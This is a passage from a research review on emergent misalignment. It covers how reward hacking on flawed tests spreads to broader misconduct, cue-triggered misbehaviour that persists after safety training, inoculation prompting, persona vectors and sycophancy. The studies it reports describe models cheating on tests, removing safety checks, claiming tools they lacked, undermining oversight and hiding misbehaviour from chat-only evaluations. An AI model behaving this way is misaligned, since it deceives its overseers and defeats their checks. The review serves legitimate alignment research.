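The second stage returned the models to their original behaviour within a few steps, however long the first stage had lasted. The researchers then started the third stage from versions that showed the trait about as often as before any training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage still relearned the trait faster. The same was true of broad misbehaviour learned from bad examples.

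Their theory offers an explanation. If a trait appears in a share p of replies, a small update changes that share in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p) \times (\text{how far the update favours wording typical of the trait})$$

The theory applies this to each word in turn. Two models that show a trait equally often can still learn it at different speeds if one model's replies with the trait already resemble the training examples more closely. Huang, Chen and Dong couldn't measure these quantities in a large model, so their experiments fit the theory but don't test it directly.

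They also found that models trained on safe answers in a single fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied safe answers. If training against a critic works the same way, a stock phrase may be easier to remove than a habit that the model expresses in many ways.

Experiments on relearning can mislead when the training sets differ in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again, so its apparent resistance had come largely from the length of the answers.

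### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after GPT-4o was trained to imitate 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on examples, and Rao and colleagues summarise that models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on minor hacks greatly increased successful hacking on tasks where the harm was worse.

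None of this establishes that a critic would have the same effect. An example gives the model every word of a bad answer, often written by another model told to behave badly, while a reward is a single number for an answer the model wrote itself.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where they could cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight, although they were rewarded only for the programming.

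Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would usually fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. Their misalignment score averaged eight ratings of staged conversations and two measures from scenarios in which the model could harm someone, either to avoid being monitored or to gain influence. The score rose as the model learned to cheat. It didn't rise in runs that never learned to cheat or in a version of the task without the loopholes, so the rewarded cheating is the likely cause.

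*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the critic's effect even more cleanly by comparing two copies of an OpenAI o3-mini model trained on the same programming tasks with different graders. The copy whose grader missed tampering with the tests cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

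Both copies scored 0% on the main test, which measures how often a model gives malicious or unethical answers to 44 questions. But the cheating copy more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

The same paper tested graders that rewarded wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it repeated both kinds of training with examples instead of rewards. The results form a neat grid:

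| | Cheating on programming tests | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from a reward (o3-mini) | 0% on the main test, but more deception | Broad misbehaviour |
| Learned from examples (GPT-4o) | 0% on the main test, but more deception | Broad misbehaviour |

In these experiments, what the model learned mattered more than whether it learned from a reward or from examples. A critic that made mistakes on programming tests had a narrower effect than one that openly favoured bad advice. The wider spread in the Anthropic and Llama experiments may be partly due to their tests, which included long tasks and staged scenarios as well as short questions.

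### Safety training and hidden triggers

Broad misbehaviour can seem easy to remove even when some of it remains. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. About 120 examples reduced bad answers on the main test to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. But some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

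Anthropic's models were harder to repair. The company gave them ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour then disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed this.

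Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models trained on examples. They tested each model on standard questions, then added a cue that resembled its bad training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous, while the rest were ordinary. The model gave no bad answers when a user asked how to make money quickly. When the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were bad, even though the question was not about recipes.

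| Training | Cue | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | An instruction to answer as a piece of Python code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Near zero | 0.41% |
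| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A claim that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues don't produce bad answers by themselves. The original GPT-4o gave none when told to answer as code, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none when told the answer was for a class.

Mixing bad examples with good ones hid a large effect, since more than a fifth of the answers were still bad when the cue was present. Training on good examples afterwards reduced bad answers much more. The 0.41% in the third row is roughly ten bad answers out of about 2,400, which is evidence that some effect remained, but not that it was large.

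A developer who doesn't know which training data were bad would struggle to guess the right cue. For a habit learned from a critic, the natural prompts to check are those that resemble the training prompts, especially ones that mention a grader, a rating or a test.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a habit from spreading. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it afterwards. Jose and Stastny told their model, for example, that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Anthropic's version reduced misalignment by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, and the company has since adopted the method to train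 its Claude models. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

One explanation is that the instruction leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time and training raises this to 90%. The odds of cheating grow almost 900-fold. If an instruction already makes the model cheat half the time, training only has to multiply the odds by nine to reach 90%. Even if all of that change carried over to prompts without the instruction, the model would cheat on only about 8% of them.

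Two papers from 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method. In the paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better during it, as this explanation predicts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. In the paper by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, a single word could change how well an instruction protected. Instructions that mentioned malice protected almost completely against the effects of insecure code, while those that mentioned only being evil protected somewhat less.

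Another explanation is that the model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and the instruction breaks that link. If so, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable might also break the link. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

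The documents may have been too few to override what the model had learned from far more text, but such documents could still create a new link. When other documents associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason about ethics that way. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

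### When inoculation creates its own trigger

An inoculated model may learn to misbehave only when the instruction is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every task during training with the instruction and on almost none once it was removed. Developers want this result, provided that nothing else triggers the misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions quite different from the one used in training could also lead a model to give bad answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. The trained model later gave bad answers when told to be direct and honest, but the original GPT-4.1 did not when given the same instruction.

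In another experiment, the training data led models to adopt the persona of a notorious dictator. Without inoculation, the models gave the dictator's name as their own 31% of the time. Inoculation mostly prevented this, using a prompt that told the models to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. But restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also triggered the persona in some models. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so these figures show only what can happen.

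Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this problem, because the model learns from its own answers and often reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the inoculation prompt later, GPT-4.1 produced bad answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

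Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training it on only the final answers, with the reasoning deleted, still reduced the rate to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something about the answers other than the written reasoning. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

Other methods have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties bad behaviour to an invented word for a quarantined environment. The resulting model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a quarantine cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger. It pairs good examples with a range of other instructions, including the opposite of the inoculation prompt, so the model has to learn exactly which instruction goes with the bad behaviour.

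### Measuring a trait inside the model

Behavioural tests can miss a trait that appears only with the right cue, so some researchers also examine the model's internal activations. A trait often corresponds to a direction in these activations, called a persona vector. As Lambert explains, researchers can find this vector automatically from a description of the trait, then track it during training. They can also add it to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait in order to fit the data. Inoculation prompts work on much the same principle.

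Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an internal feature that is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in models trained on bad examples. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data were bad and the model still scored 0% for misbehaviour on the main test. It was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which also scored 0%.

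In the experiment with flawed tests, Beigi and colleagues found directions for judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether it will pass the tests, and working out how to exploit the tests. These appeared in that order, at about steps 22, 43 and 96, well before hacking became common at step 164. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy. However, it also made the model fail the flawed tests more often.

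Internal measures can also help explain why triggers are hard to predict. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of wording or meaning was a worse predictor. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

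A behaviour can return even when an internal feature linked to it is blocked. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misbehaviour returned with further passes, probably because it arose through another internal route. Earlier work had linked sudden shifts in the trained weights to the onset of misbehaviour, but Rao and colleagues also found that the two didn't reliably coincide.

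### Sycophancy

None of these experiments rewarded a model for flattery or persuasion, reversed the reward and then counted the steps to relapse, and none measured attention-seeking. The nearest result on persuasion is that the cheating o3-mini model answered confidently without the tools it needed, but nobody tested whether people believed its answers. The simulated prosecutor described earlier is more relevant to whether behaviour spreads, because it also fabricated more claims in settings outside its training, though its reward was never reversed.

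In one of four settings, Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation against sycophancy using the greatest-common-divisor task that Africa and Mani later used. Instructions that didn't make the model more sycophantic before training gave no protection. Three instructions that did make it very sycophantic also worked poorly, so drawing out the behaviour seems necessary but not sufficient for protection.

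Some sycophancy appears before any critic is involved. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the internal direction for sycophancy while models learned to predict ordinary text, and found that most of the change came early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which a model began to follow a user's suggested answer within its first few billion words or word fragments of training. At that stage, the model rarely gave up a correct answer just because a user challenged it, but this behaviour appeared after post-training. Post-training usually includes both examples and rewards, so this comparison can't separate the critic's effect from that of the examples.

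Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the training data seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO on neutral comparisons. A model needed at least 75,000 comparisons to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset, but removing over 70% of that dataset made no difference. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the training method. That seems too strong, because a slight preference for agreeable answers across most of the comparisons would produce the same results. Either way, developers couldn't remove the sycophancy by deleting a few bad examples.
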